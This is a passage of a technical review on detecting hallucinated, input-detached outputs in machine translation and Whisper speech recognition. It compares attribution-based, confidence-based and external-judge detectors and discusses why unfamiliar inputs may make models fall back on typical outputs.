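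The second pattern, called staticity, is measured by the cosine similarity between source contributions at neighbouring stages of the output. With three source tokens, contributions of (1, 0, 0) followed by (0, 1, 0) give 0, and (1, 0, 0) twice in a row gives 1. Staticity was about two standard deviations higher in fluent hallucinations than in good translations, and about three higher in repetitive hallucinations. When calculated from attention weights instead, it was lower in fluent hallucinations than in good translations.

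Xu and colleagues used these patterns to build a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters, which they trained on about 1,000 altered sentences. They tested it on unaltered text from outside the translation models' training domain. The German–English model translated European Union legislation, and the English–Chinese model translated TED talks. Bilingual annotators labelled 423 German–English outputs and 408 English–Chinese outputs, and judged 45% and 27% of them, respectively, to be detached. The researchers had deliberately included many poor translations.

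The comparison included COMET-QE; LASER, which compares the meanings of two sentences; and XLM-R, a large multilingual model that was fine-tuned on about 300,000 artificial examples. The table gives AUROC.

| Detector | German–English, law | English–Chinese, talks |
|---|---|---|
| Source-contribution classifier | 91.4 | 96.5 |
| The same features from attention | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| Translation model's own probability | 37.7 | 49.8 |
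| COMET-QE | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| LASER | 89.5 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned XLM-R | 45.6 | 93.3 |

Staticity contributed most to the classifier's performance. Removing it lowered the AUROC to 76.6 and 80.0, whereas removing the concentration and position features hardly changed it. Xu and colleagues attribute XLM-R's collapse on legislation to the larger domain gap. The language pair also changed, so the cause is uncertain, but the result shows that a detector can itself fail on unfamiliar text.

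The classifier missed some hallucinations that began with rare words. One German source, in capitals, describes goods shipped in the condition in which they were sent for exhibition. The model produced "IN which YOU WILL BE EXCLUSIVE". Xu and colleagues think such errors come from mistranslating a long stretch of rare words rather than from abnormal behaviour during generation.

Of the detectors described so far, this one has the most direct evidence of working outside the translation model's training domain. However, the test measured how well it picked out detached translations of legal text, not whether it could tell that the legal text was unfamiliar. Testing the latter would require comparing its scores for faithful legal translations with its scores for faithful news translations.

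### How far the two findings conflict

Dale and colleagues detected hallucinations by a low source share, while Xu and colleagues found that the share was slightly higher in hallucinations. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Xu and colleagues measured the overall share only in hallucinations they had provoked. For natural hallucinations, they used features that described how the credit was distributed within the source, regardless of its total, so they did not test Dale and colleagues' signal on them.

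The two teams' different attribution methods may not be the main reason for their disagreement. Voita and colleagues had used relevance propagation, as Xu and colleagues did, and found that the source's share fell clearly after a random opening. Xu and colleagues suggest that hallucinations a model writes by itself differ from those that start with words supplied by an experimenter. Yet the German–English hallucinations in the annotated corpus were also the model's own, and ALTI was low for them. The disagreement remains unresolved because neither team scored the same outputs with both methods.

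An output can be detached even when its source share is normal. Suppose that, for every word of a translation, 70% of the attribution goes to the same comma in the source. The source share would look normal, but the translation would hardly depend on what the sentence means. Onyshchuk and colleagues found a related pattern, fixed attention, in fully detached outputs of the German–English model. A low source share and a fixed focus may well occur together in those outputs. A monitor that measured both would be safer than one that relied on the source share alone.

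### The model's own confidence

Seq-Logprob is the average log-probability of the output tokens,

(1/L) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where L is the length of the output. A score of −0.74 means that the model gave its tokens a typical probability of 0.48. In the original tests on the German–English corpus, Guerreiro and colleagues found that this simple score beat every earlier method designed for hallucinations. It did about as well as COMET, which has the advantage of a reference translation.

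This is surprising, because a model can be very confident while it recites a stock phrase. Suppose the first token of a stock sentence has a probability of 0.05 and each of the next nine has 0.9. The sentence's score, its mean log-probability per token, is −0.39. A correct translation with a probability of 0.6 at every token scores −0.51 and so looks more suspect. Such cases may explain the result on legislation, where probability did worse than guessing. Xu and colleagues observed that their models gave low scores to faithful translations with rare words and high scores to hallucinations made of common words.

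The input can also cause low probability. Dale and colleagues selected the following examples by hand from NLLB-200's English–Spanish translations.

| English input | Spanish output | Seq-Logprob | ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full sentence about Larry Grayson and Wikipedia | Correct | −0.74 | 0.64 |
| Kemet. | Kemet. (correct) | −2.76 | 0.69 |
| Jeez. | Dios mío. (correct) | −1.99 | 0.58 |
| Bye, | Hasta luego, amigo. (adds "friend") | −2.58 | 0.58 |
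| Oh | ¿Por qué no lo haces? ("Why don't you do it?") | −2.18 | 0.37 |
| A date and time | A sentence about a social security bill | −2.40 | 0.23 |

Seq-Logprob is low for all five short inputs, two of which the model translated correctly. ALTI is clearly low only for the last two, where the output has nothing to do with the input. Dale and colleagues note that very short inputs are unusual in the model's training data and that its confidence on them is often low even when its translation is correct. The low scores for the two correct translations are false alarms when looking for hallucinations, but they could help flag unfamiliar input that a measure of detachment would miss. Six selected examples cannot show how often this happens.

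Guerreiro and colleagues also tested dropout dissimilarity. The model translates the same source ten more times with dropout switched on, and the score is the average similarity between these versions and the original,

(1/10) Σᵢ sim(hᵢ, y),

where hᵢ is one of the new versions and sim compares wording. Low similarity is suspect. The score found a good proportion of the hallucinations, but Seq-Logprob had already flagged most of them without the cost of ten further translations. A detached output that the model repeats each time would also look stable and escape detection.

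A third score comes closer to measuring dependence on the input. For each output word, Dale and colleagues compared the model's log-probability given the source with its log-probability given an empty source:

log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | empty, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If "machines" has a probability of 0.9 with or without the source, the difference in log-probability is 0. If "found" has a probability of 0.6 with the source and 0.001 without it, the difference is 6.4. In languages with plenty of training text, this comparison identified hallucinated words better than ordinary log-probability. It needs only the model's probabilities, not its internal vectors. However, an empty source is also unusual input, so the model may behave oddly when given one.

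### Asking another model

The external detectors compare the source and the translation without using information about how the translation model produced its output. LaBSE turns each sentence into a vector and measures how similar the two vectors are. The XNLI detector uses a model to estimate the probability that each sentence follows from the other, then multiplies the two probabilities. COMET-QE predicts how a person would rate the translation.

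COMET-QE, a model that estimates translation quality, missed almost all the fully detached outputs on the German–English corpus, though it detected other translation errors well. Guerreiro and colleagues think its training data contained too few bad translations. If so, a fluent sentence unrelated to its source would be unlike almost anything the model had learned to rate. When they kept only the translations that both Seq-Logprob and COMET-QE had flagged, they lost nearly 80% of the hallucinations that Seq-Logprob had found.

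LaBSE learned to rank translations of a sentence against each other, which probably explains why it placed fully detached, strongly detached and other translations in roughly the right order. XNLI's scores clustered near 0 and 1, so they separated fully detached outputs from correct ones but gave little indication of how severe the detachment was. XNLI also flagged many translations that left something out, because the source then contains information that does not follow from the translation.

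COMET-QE failed in some tests but did much better in those by Xu and colleagues. A later quality model, CometKiwi, reached an AUROC of 87.0 for all types of hallucination on the German–English corpus. Still, an operator cannot assume that a model that rates ordinary translations accurately will also detect detached ones.

### Languages without a good judge

An external detector must also handle both languages. The NLLB-200 test covers ten translation directions with plenty of training text and six with little. The six involve Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. The table gives Dale and colleagues' average AUROC for detecting hallucinations and omissions together. BLASER-QE is a model that estimates translation quality using sentence vectors for very many languages.

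| Detector | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 69 | 67 |
| ALTI | 62 | 67 |
| COMET-QE | 71 | 63 |
| LaBSE | 83 | 67 |
| XNLI | 79 | 52 |
| BLASER-QE | 85 | 79 |

LaBSE and XNLI lost most of their advantage where the translation model was weakest, while the internal signals changed little. BLASER-QE still performed best, so an external evaluator can work even for these languages. But for Yoruba to Spanish, a direction absent from NLLB-200's training data, it reached only 61, the same as Seq-Logprob and slightly below ALTI's 63.

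Internal signals are therefore most useful when an operator has no reliable second model to judge the translations. Under hidden distribution shift, the same unfamiliar text may cause both the translation model and the judge to perform poorly. Internal signals avoid the judge's errors, but unfamiliar text can also make them less reliable, as the probability scores on legislation show.

### Combining detectors and moving to newer models

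Because the detectors make different mistakes, combining them can work better than using any one alone. In *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation*, Himmi, Staerman and colleagues (2024) rescaled the scores of several detectors to a common range and took their weighted sum. The method needs no labelled hallucinations, and about 1,000 reference translations were enough to set the scales. They tested it on the German–English corpus and on the ten high-resource directions from the NLLB-200 test, measuring false positive rates at 90% recall.

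| Detectors | AUROC, German–English | False positives | AUROC, NLLB-200 | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 83.4 | 59% | 86.7 | 29% |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 27% | 88.8 | 35% |
| Internal signals combined | 89.1 | 43% | 89.9 | 30% |
| All combined | 94.1 | 17% | 91.2 | 29% |

On NLLB-200, the three internal signals together did slightly better than LaBSE. The combination of all detectors had the highest AUROC in both tests, but on NLLB-200 it produced no fewer false alarms than Seq-Logprob alone. The practical gain therefore depends on the threshold an operator needs. Hallucinations make up nearly 35% of the NLLB-200 examples, a far higher share than in normal use.

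Xu and colleagues ran a more realistic test on 10,000 ordinary news sentences translated by an English–Chinese model. They set each detector to flag 1% of the translations. Their classifier agreed with LASER on nine, with a precision of 89%, and with XLM-R on 12, with a precision of 83%. Requiring two detectors to agree makes alarms more trustworthy but misses hallucinations that only one of them finds.

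Attribution also works on larger translation models. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues used ALTI+ to count detached outputs in the M2M-100 models. They found that the source's share was generally lower for translations out of English than into it, and that hallucination rates were higher, at 4.1% against 2.3% for the medium-sized model. Part of this difference could come from the measurement, since a fixed threshold flags more outputs where the share is lower. A monitor would need a separate baseline for each translation direction.

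An outside operator cannot compute ALTI+ for closed models such as ChatGPT, which makes external judges more attractive. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) tests openly available language models as judges. The judge receives a source and two candidate translations and has to pick the one that contains a hallucination. This is easier than monitoring a live system, where the operator usually has only one translation and does not know whether anything is wrong with it.

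## Why unfamiliar input can lose its influence

Researchers have tested most of the detectors described so far on familiar text. Detached outputs would be a more credible sign of distribution shift if unfamiliar input lost its influence for a general reason, not just because of weaknesses particular to translation models. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a reason, based mainly on image models.

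### The best answer that ignores the input

Suppose a network had to give the same output for every input. Its best choice would be the output with the lowest average loss over the training data, which Kang, Setlur and colleagues call the optimal constant solution:

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the correct answer for training example *i* and L is the loss. The inputs do not appear in the formula. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing between categories, the solution is the frequency of each category in the training data. If 60% of the training photographs show cats, 30% dogs and 10% birds, the network would give those three probabilities for every photograph. With squared error, the solution is the average of the correct answers. With the third loss they tested, Gaussian negative log-likelihood, the network predicts a value and its uncertainty,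 and the solution is the average value with a wide margin of uncertainty.

They hypothesize that predictions move towards this constant as inputs become less like the training data. They tested this on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. For example, they trained a model on product photographs of household objects and tested it on clip art. To measure the size of each shift, they trained a small classifier to distinguish the test inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 means that it could not tell them apart, and 1 means that it always could. For all three losses, predictions were generally closer to the optimal constant solution when the score was higher. With the Gaussian loss, the predicted uncertainty grew, as the hypothesis requires, which would not happen if networks simply produced smaller numbers for strange inputs.

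The evidence is weakest for text. The text model classified Amazon reviews, and the shifted test set came from different reviewers. To amplify the shift, the researchers kept only the reviews that the model had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have brought the predictions closer to the constant. The researchers acknowledge that the measure of shift is also imperfect. A test set containing only one kind of training example would be easy to tell apart from the full training set, but the model would probably handle it well.

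The constant depends on the loss, so a developer can choose what a model falls back on. In one experiment, a model predicted the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the correct one of ten image classes, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. A policy that ignores the image and always names the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant policy is to abstain. As the images became noisier, the model abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because nothing in its training encouraged abstaining. Standard translation training resembles that of the ordinary classifier, since every source in the training data comes with a translation.

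### How the signal shrinks

A typical layer computes σ(Wφ + b), where φ is the vector it receives, W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of biases that are the same for every input, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. For example, W might have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), and b might be (0.5, 1). Wφ then depends only on the first number in φ.

| Vector received | Wφ | Wφ + b |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar: (3, 0.5) | (6, 3) | (6.5, 4) |
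| Unfamiliar: (0.2, 3) | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.9, 1.2) |
| Unfamiliar: (0.1, −3) | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.7, 1.1) |

All three vectors have a length of about 3. The two unfamiliar ones point in nearly opposite directions, yet they produce almost the same result, mostly the biases. If the next layers also respond to only a few directions, even less of the difference remains.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues found each part of this process in networks that classified rotated digits and noisy photographs. As the shift grew, less of each representation lay in the directions to which the weights respond most. In the later layers, the product Wφ became shorter than for training inputs, increasingly so with each layer. When they set the representation in a late layer to zero, so that only the constants in the layers after it determined the output, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. They saw similar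 trends in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, and tested on sketches.

They also proved a version of the mechanism for a simplified network,

f(x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} … σ(W₁x)),

where σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The network has no biases and sorts inputs of length at most 1 into two classes. Training uses gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It favours solutions with small weights, and in deep and wide networks this pushes each weight matrix towards rank one, meaning that it responds to essentially a single direction. The theorem limits the average size of the output if the representations of unfamiliar inputs have little overlap with that direction in any one layer. Another result shows that training inputs keep long representations, provided that the network fits them well and there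 are enough of them.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues hypothesize that unfamiliar inputs will miss the important direction. Their measurements support this, but the proof does not show it. Their explanation of why the constants match the optimal solution also depends on an assumption about the training data. A single bias added at the end depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes, and it approximates the optimal constant solution if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set. The theorem does not cover attention, so applying it to Transformers is an extrapolation.

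### Exceptions and later evidence

Adversarial inputs, which an experimenter alters slightly to cause a wrong answer, did not follow this pattern. They were easy to distinguish from ordinary digits, but the predictions moved away from the constant and the representations became longer, possibly because the alterations push an input towards the directions that the weights respond to.

The second exception arose without an adversary, in a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Its predictions moved towards the constant when the researchers blurred the images, but away from the constant when they added impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels. The noisier the image, the higher the predicted age. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

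Later work on image classifiers casts doubt on the idea that representations shrink, as a rule, on unfamiliar input. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined 44 ImageNet models and reported that unfamiliar inputs do not generally have shorter feature vectors than familiar ones. Vector length varied strongly between and within classes, though plain black or single-colour images did often produce short vectors. The results show that vector length alone is an unreliable sign of shift, but they do not address how close the predictions come to the optimal constant solution.

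Other research, reviewed in *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026), finds that a ReLU network's output continues in a straight line far from the training data and so can grow without limit. Both findings can hold if they concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so very large inputs can produce very large outputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues' theorem excludes such inputs by limiting their length, but it still allows inputs like a rotated digit, which is unfamiliar but no larger than an upright one.

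Network design also affects how a model responds to unfamiliar input. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's values to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer normalisation keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded. Without it, some training sets lead to unlimited growth. Transformers contain many such layers, but a bounded output need not be close to the optimal constant solution and can still depend on the input.

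### What a constant answer becomes in text

If a translation model had to ignore both the source and the text it has already written, its optimal constant solution would be to predict each token according to its frequency in the training data, and it would write mostly commas and articles. If it had to ignore only the source, it would minimize average loss by acting as an unconditional language model of the target side of the training data. This solution is constant in that it is the same for every source, but its predictions still depend on the text so far, so it can produce fluent, typical sentences.

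Extending the finding from images to text is an inference, because Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested no model that generates text. For it to hold, the source must lose its influence while the text already written keeps its own. This is plausible because the decoder's own words usually resemble the training text even when the source is unfamiliar. It is especially plausible in a model that relies too heavily on those words because of exposure bias.

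Herold, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Model Integration for Neural Machine Translation*, provide indirect evidence that translation models contain such a language model. They trained an English–German system on talks, and adding a separate language model trained on news raised its BLEU score from 28.9 to 30.0. Also subtracting an estimate of the translation model's internal language model raised the score to as much as 31.7, presumably because the two language models no longer competed.

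Some of the translation results described earlier fit the theory poorly. The output "Sughum gravecorn" is not the typical legal sentence that the theory predicts. Xu and colleagues also found that the source's share of the credit was slightly higher in the hallucinations they provoked. If the source signal simply shrinks, that share should fall. Layer normalisation may explain this, because it would restore the length of a weakened signal without restoring its content.

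### Fallback in language models

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports the clearest test in language models. Kang, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions. A question counted as unfamiliar if the model had given the correct answer a low probability before fine-tuning. In one version, they spread the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached the distribution of correct answers to the unfamiliar questions in its training data.

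A second experiment used short factual questions. One model was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave this answer more often as test questions became less familiar. Another was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned to questions at random, and its use of the phrase did not vary with familiarity. The fallback therefore came from the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, whereas the 2023 hypothesis concerns the average over all training data. The test questions had the same format as the training questions and were unfamiliar only in content, so this was a narrower shift than a new domain.

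Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked inside language models for a fallback on token frequencies, which is the optimal constant solution for next-token prediction. They found that one direction in the final layer encodes these frequencies, and that the prediction approximately satisfies

p(w | context) ∝ p_freq(w)^λ · L(w),

where p_freq(w) is the frequency of token *w* in a large body of text and L(w) represents the influence of the context. A larger λ means more reliance on frequency. It rose when a prompt changed from "In the Louvre" to the vaguer "In this world", and fell as a coherent encyclopedia article went on. When the researchers joined two unrelated articles, λ jumped at the join and then fell again. With shuffled words it stayed high throughout.

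These tests changed how informative the context was, which is different from how familiar it was. For example, an unfamiliar legal text may contain plenty of information that a model cannot use. The effect was also generally weaker in larger models, which had a λ closer to 0. For Llama-3.1-70B, λ was negative, meaning that the model suppressed common tokens. A frequency-based warning sign found in a small model might therefore be much weaker in a large one.

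A model's reliance on frequency can change its answers. Multiplying λ by 0.65 in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reduced its errors on school mathematics problems by 14%. Before the change, the model failed to count the host of a birthday party in one problem because it ranked a comma above the word "invited", which would have led to the right answer. All nine models in a wider test improved at their best setting, but the gain was statistically significant in only two.

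A model can fall back on something other than a typical sentence. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) treats repetition, degenerate text and hallucination as related responses to uncertainty, and reports that larger models resort to the more complex ones. An unfamiliar input might therefore make a weak model repeat itself visibly and a stronger one invent something plausible.

### Measuring dependence on the input

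The theory suggests a general form of the comparison that Dale and colleagues made with an empty source. For an output *y* and an input *x*,

dependence = log p(y | x) − log p(y)

For text, one can calculate this for each token, given the text before it, and add up the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a token has a log-probability of −0.4 with the source and −3.0 without it, the difference is 2.6 nats, so the source made the token about 13 times more probable. If the values are −1.2 and −1.3, the difference is 0.1 nats, so the source made the token only about 1.1 times more probable. A negative difference means the source made the token less probable.

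*It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it* (2020) averages this quantity over a corpus to compare how hard languages are to translate, and calls the average cross-mutual information. It scores human translations, whereas a monitor would have to score the model's own output. *Prevent the Language Model from being Overconfident in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) is more relevant here. It compares a translation model with a language model and interprets a small gap as a sign that the translation model may have degraded into a language model, causing it to hallucinate. It also warns that the gap may be small for articles and similar words even in good translations.

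As with the source's share of attribution, an average over all tokens can mislead. *OmniConfess* (2026) applies a similar log-ratio to models that process several kinds of input, such as images and sound. In their hallucinated outputs, the top 20% of tokens accounted for 82% of the total dependence. A largely detached output could therefore have a fairly high average because a few words follow the input closely.

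### Estimating the probability without the source

The exact value of p(y) is the average of p(y | x) over all possible source sentences, weighted by how common they are. Nobody can compute this average, so researchers use substitutes. Herold and colleagues compared five on their English–German system. The table gives each substitute's perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) and the BLEU score after subtracting that substitute as described above.

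| Estimate of the internal language model | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Separate language model trained on the same German text | 109.9 | 31.2 |
| Encoder output set to zero | 251.3 | 30.8 |
| Encoder output replaced by its average | 240.9 | 31.1 |
| Cross-attention output replaced by its average | 244.2 | 30.6 |
| Cross-attention replaced by a small trained module | 108.4 | 31.7 |

The choice of method has a large effect on measured dependence. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so replacing the separate language model with a zeroed encoder would raise the dependence of this text by log(251.3 / 109.9), or 0.83 nats per token, even though the translations would be the same. An operator therefore cannot apply a threshold from one method to another. Herold and colleagues point out that the lowest perplexity is not necessarily best, because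 a good language model may be a poor estimate of what this translation model has learned.

According to *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022), setting the encoder output to zero is reasonable for speech from the training domain, but the resulting estimate becomes unpredictable on speech from a different one. The method may therefore be least reliable on the speech that a monitor for distribution shift is meant to detect.

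A random sentence can also stand in for the true source. In *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023) reasoned that a detached translation should be about as probable given a random source as given the true one. During decoding, they therefore penalised tokens that were also probable given a random source. Across 57 translation directions, the share of translations with almost no overlap with the reference fell from 7.3% to 2.4% in the small M2M-100 model. This count includes output in the wrong language, but the size of the reduction suggests the comparison identifies many detached outputs. Average quality fell slightly in high-resource directions.

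A random source can make dependence look too high or too low. Suppose that half of all sources give the first token of an output a probability of 0.5 and the other half give it 0.001. Its true probability without the source is about 0.25, which has a logarithm of −1.4. A single random source gives a logarithm of either −0.7 or −6.9, averaging −3.8, so the measured dependence would on average be 2.4 nats too high. Averaging the probabilities from many sources before taking the logarithm avoids this error. Dependence looks too low if the random sentences come from the same document as the true source. In a leaflet about face masks, "mask" is probable given almost any sentence, so a correct use of the word would seem to depend little on its source.

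### What a detector should find and miss

If reversion also occurs with text, outputs should depend less on their inputs as the inputs become less familiar, and different unfamiliar inputs should receive increasingly similar outputs. An experimenter could test this by having a model translate texts that are increasingly unlike its training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues say they do not know which kinds of shift cause reversion or how strong it will be, so the theory gives no threshold. Low dependence can also have other causes, such as mismatched training pairs.

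A fallback answer can also show high dependence on the input. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" with probability 0.9 to an unfamiliar question, but with probability 0.05 on average over all questions. The dependence is log(0.9 / 0.05), or 2.9 nats, because the question's unfamiliarity made the answer much more likely. The log-ratio would therefore not flag the answer, even though its wording is the same for every unfamiliar question. An operator would have to count such answers separately.

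A detector that looks for low dependence fails most seriously when an unfamiliar input strongly influences a wrong output, as impulse noise did with the predicted ages. In translation, a model trained on news might translate the German word *Mutter* as "mother" in a machine manual, where it means a nut. If "mother" has a log-probability of −0.2 with the source and −7.0 without it, the dependence is 6.8 nats. The detector would miss this error because it follows directly from the source, even though the model is outside the range of inputs it handles well.

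## Tests in speech recognition

Speech recognition is the closest test outside translation, because a recording should determine its transcript almost completely. Most of the research concerns Whisper, an encoder-decoder Transformer that OpenAI released in 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Its encoder converts up to 30 seconds of sound into vectors, and its decoder writes the text. When nobody is speaking, the correct output is no text, a case that rarely arises in translation.

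### Hallucination rates and measured shift

In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) evaluated 20 models on recordings that included audiobooks, meetings, court hearings and mock medical consultations, sampling 1,000 from each test set. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, compared each output with a human transcript and classified it as a hallucination, another error or no error. The hallucination error rate is the share of recordings whose output was classified as a hallucination.

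The table gives this rate for three of the models, with the word error rate in brackets. Word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in the human transcript, so it can exceed 100%.

| Recordings | Whisper large-v3 | SeamlessM4T large | wav2vec2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 0.3% (2.2%) | 0.5% (3.4%) | 0.0% (6.5%) |
| Company earnings calls | 0.4% (3.4%) | 3.6% (14.7%) | 1.0% (19.6%) |
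| Medical consultations | 4.5% (19.2%) | 27.4% (44.5%) | 13.7% (47.9%) |
| Meetings | 10.1% (23.4%) | 46.2% (63.7%) | 22.7% (53.0%) |
| US Supreme Court | 15.4% (18.8%) | 30.0% (34.2%) | 14.8% (32.6%) |
| Adversarial noise | 49.8% (33.3%) | 76.9% (61.2%) | 96.5% (100.1%) |

To measure shift, Atwany and colleagues took LibriSpeech as the starting point and computed how far the hidden representations of each other test set lay from it:

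shift = (1/L) Σₗ ‖E[hₗˢ] − E[hₗᵗ]‖²

Here L is the number of layers, and E[hₗˢ] and E[hₗᵗ] are the average vectors in layer *l* for LibriSpeech and for the other test set. If a layer's averages were (1, 2) and (4, 6), it would contribute 3² + 4² = 25. The formula compares only averages, so two collections with the same average but very different spreads would count as identical.

The rise in hallucination rate from LibriSpeech to each other test set had a correlation of 0.91 with this distance. The main results table covers 17 models and 13 test sets, including LibriSpeech. Each of the other 12 sets gives one point per model, so the correlation for a single model can rest on at most 12 points. With 12 independent points, a measured correlation of 0.91 is compatible with a true value from about 0.70 to 0.97. Adding models does not add kinds of shift, since they all transcribed the same recordings.

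This is good evidence for the first inference, that shift causes detachment, although the test sets also differ in noise, overlapping speech and microphone quality. It is little help in judging a single output, because every recording in a test set has the same shift value. The correlation therefore cannot show whether the hallucinations come from the most unusual court recordings. Whisper large-v3 did not hallucinate on about 85% of the court recordings. It also hallucinated barely more often on earnings calls than on audiobooks, so a new subject and setting do not always raise the rate.

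Word error rate correlated with shift almost as strongly as hallucination rate did, so hallucination may be one symptom of generally worse recognition rather than a specific sign of unfamiliar audio. LibriSpeech is also a questionable baseline for measuring shift in Whisper, which was trained on data from the web. Audio that differs greatly from LibriSpeech's clean, read-aloud English may still resemble Whisper's training data.

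The language model's judgements add uncertainty. In a check on 500 outputs, two people agreed with each other 71% of the time, and the model's labels matched those of one of them 60% of the time. The model's instructions also define hallucination broadly. One of their examples is a transcript that replaces paracetamol with amoxicillin and advice to rest with surgery, but still mentions the patient and the fever.

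In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) gave the same model the same instructions and compared its answers with human labels on Whisper transcripts of earnings calls. The model found 62.6% of the hallucinations, but only 30.1% of the transcripts it flagged contained one. If its false alarms are mostly ordinary mishearings, which are more common in difficult audio, they would strengthen the correlation with shift.

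The design of a model affects how visibly it fails. On conversational clips from YouTube, wav2vec2 and the audio language model Qwen2-Audio had similar word error rates (43.4% and 47.4%) but very different hallucination rates (6.2% and 32.1%). wav2vec2 has an encoder but no decoder that continues its own text. An operator who counted hallucinations would think wav2vec2 performed much better on these clips, even though it got nearly as many words wrong.

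### Stock phrases from audio without speech

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) used audio without speech, so any words in the output were hallucinations and they did not have to judge transcripts. They ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of everyday sounds, artificial noise and silence, and it produced words or numbers for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of these outputs and "thanks for watching" 10.3%. Others credited the subtitles to a volunteer captioning community.

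The type of sound did not determine the phrase. When the researchers shortened or extended clips, at most 31% of the hallucinated outputs matched the text for the original clip. Length also had a large effect on the hallucination rate. Whisper hallucinated on 52.1% of one-second clips, 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of 30-second clips.

Because the phrases recur, a filter can search for them. Barański and colleagues listed phrases that appeared more than four times and that a separate language model scored as improbable in ordinary English. "Thanks for watching" met both conditions, but "thank you" did not, and deleting it everywhere would remove too much real speech. The filter first removes repeated passages from a transcript and then deletes any phrase on the list.

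They tested the filter on speech that could be recognised correctly, with other sounds added before or after it. The added sounds raised Whisper's word error rate to 104.8%, and the filter reduced it to 17.1%. A voice activity detector, which cuts out audio without speech before transcription, reduced it to 8.0%, and using both reduced it to 6.5%. The filter also brought the number of detected hallucinations to zero, but this was inevitable because the count included only repetitions and phrases on the list.

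Beam size affected hallucination in speech recognition, as it did in Wang and Sennrich's translations of unfamiliar text. In an earlier test on speech with added sounds, the share of transcripts with a detected hallucination rose from 19.5% with a beam size of 1 to 28.2% with a beam size of 5.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) compared five versions of Whisper, including two Malay versions whose developers had added audio without speech to the training data. The table shows how often each version produced text for 42 clips of quiet room noise, 600 of music and 1,168 of other sounds. The last column shows how often it correctly transcribed typical hallucination phrases when a synthetic voice spoke them.

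| Version | Room noise | Music | Other sounds | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 63.6% |
| large-v3 | 61.9% | 97.0% | 89.9% | 69.8% |
| large-v3-turbo | 59.5% | 96.7% | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Malay, from large-v2 | 35.7% | 69.7% | 76.0% | 31.3% |
| Malay, from turbo | 16.7% | 31.0% | 9.3% | 41.1% |

These rates cannot be compared with the 40.3% above because the clips and settings differ. They also depend on what counts as a hallucination. If a lone full stop counts, all three OpenAI versions hallucinated on every clip.

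The quietest model in the table also wrote nothing for 58% of test clips in which a word or phrase was repeated. Zolkepli concludes that it had learned to write less in general, not to recognise silence. The remedy was to train large-v3 on both audio without speech and recordings of the typical phrases. In the best version, hallucination on room noise fell to 2.4% and recovery of spoken phrases rose to 82.7%. Accuracy in other languages got worse, and the average character error rate over 58 languages rose from 0.305 to 0.398.

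The stock phrases Whisper produces on silence resemble the reversion to a constant answer that Kang, Setlur and colleagues describe, but they may instead come from its training data. Web videos often end with music or silence while a caption thanks the viewers. If Whisper was trained on many such clips, silence would be a familiar input labeled with the wrong transcript, much like Raunak and colleagues' mismatched sentence pairs.

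In that case the phrase would depend on the input even though nothing in the audio supports it. Zolkepli's data suggest this. On real recordings without a voice, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase from a large list of known hallucinations, compared with roughly 18–22% on recordings from the same collection that contained speech. Such a phrase makes it more likely that nobody was speaking, but it does not show that the recording came from an unfamiliar setting.

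### Invented passages in interviews

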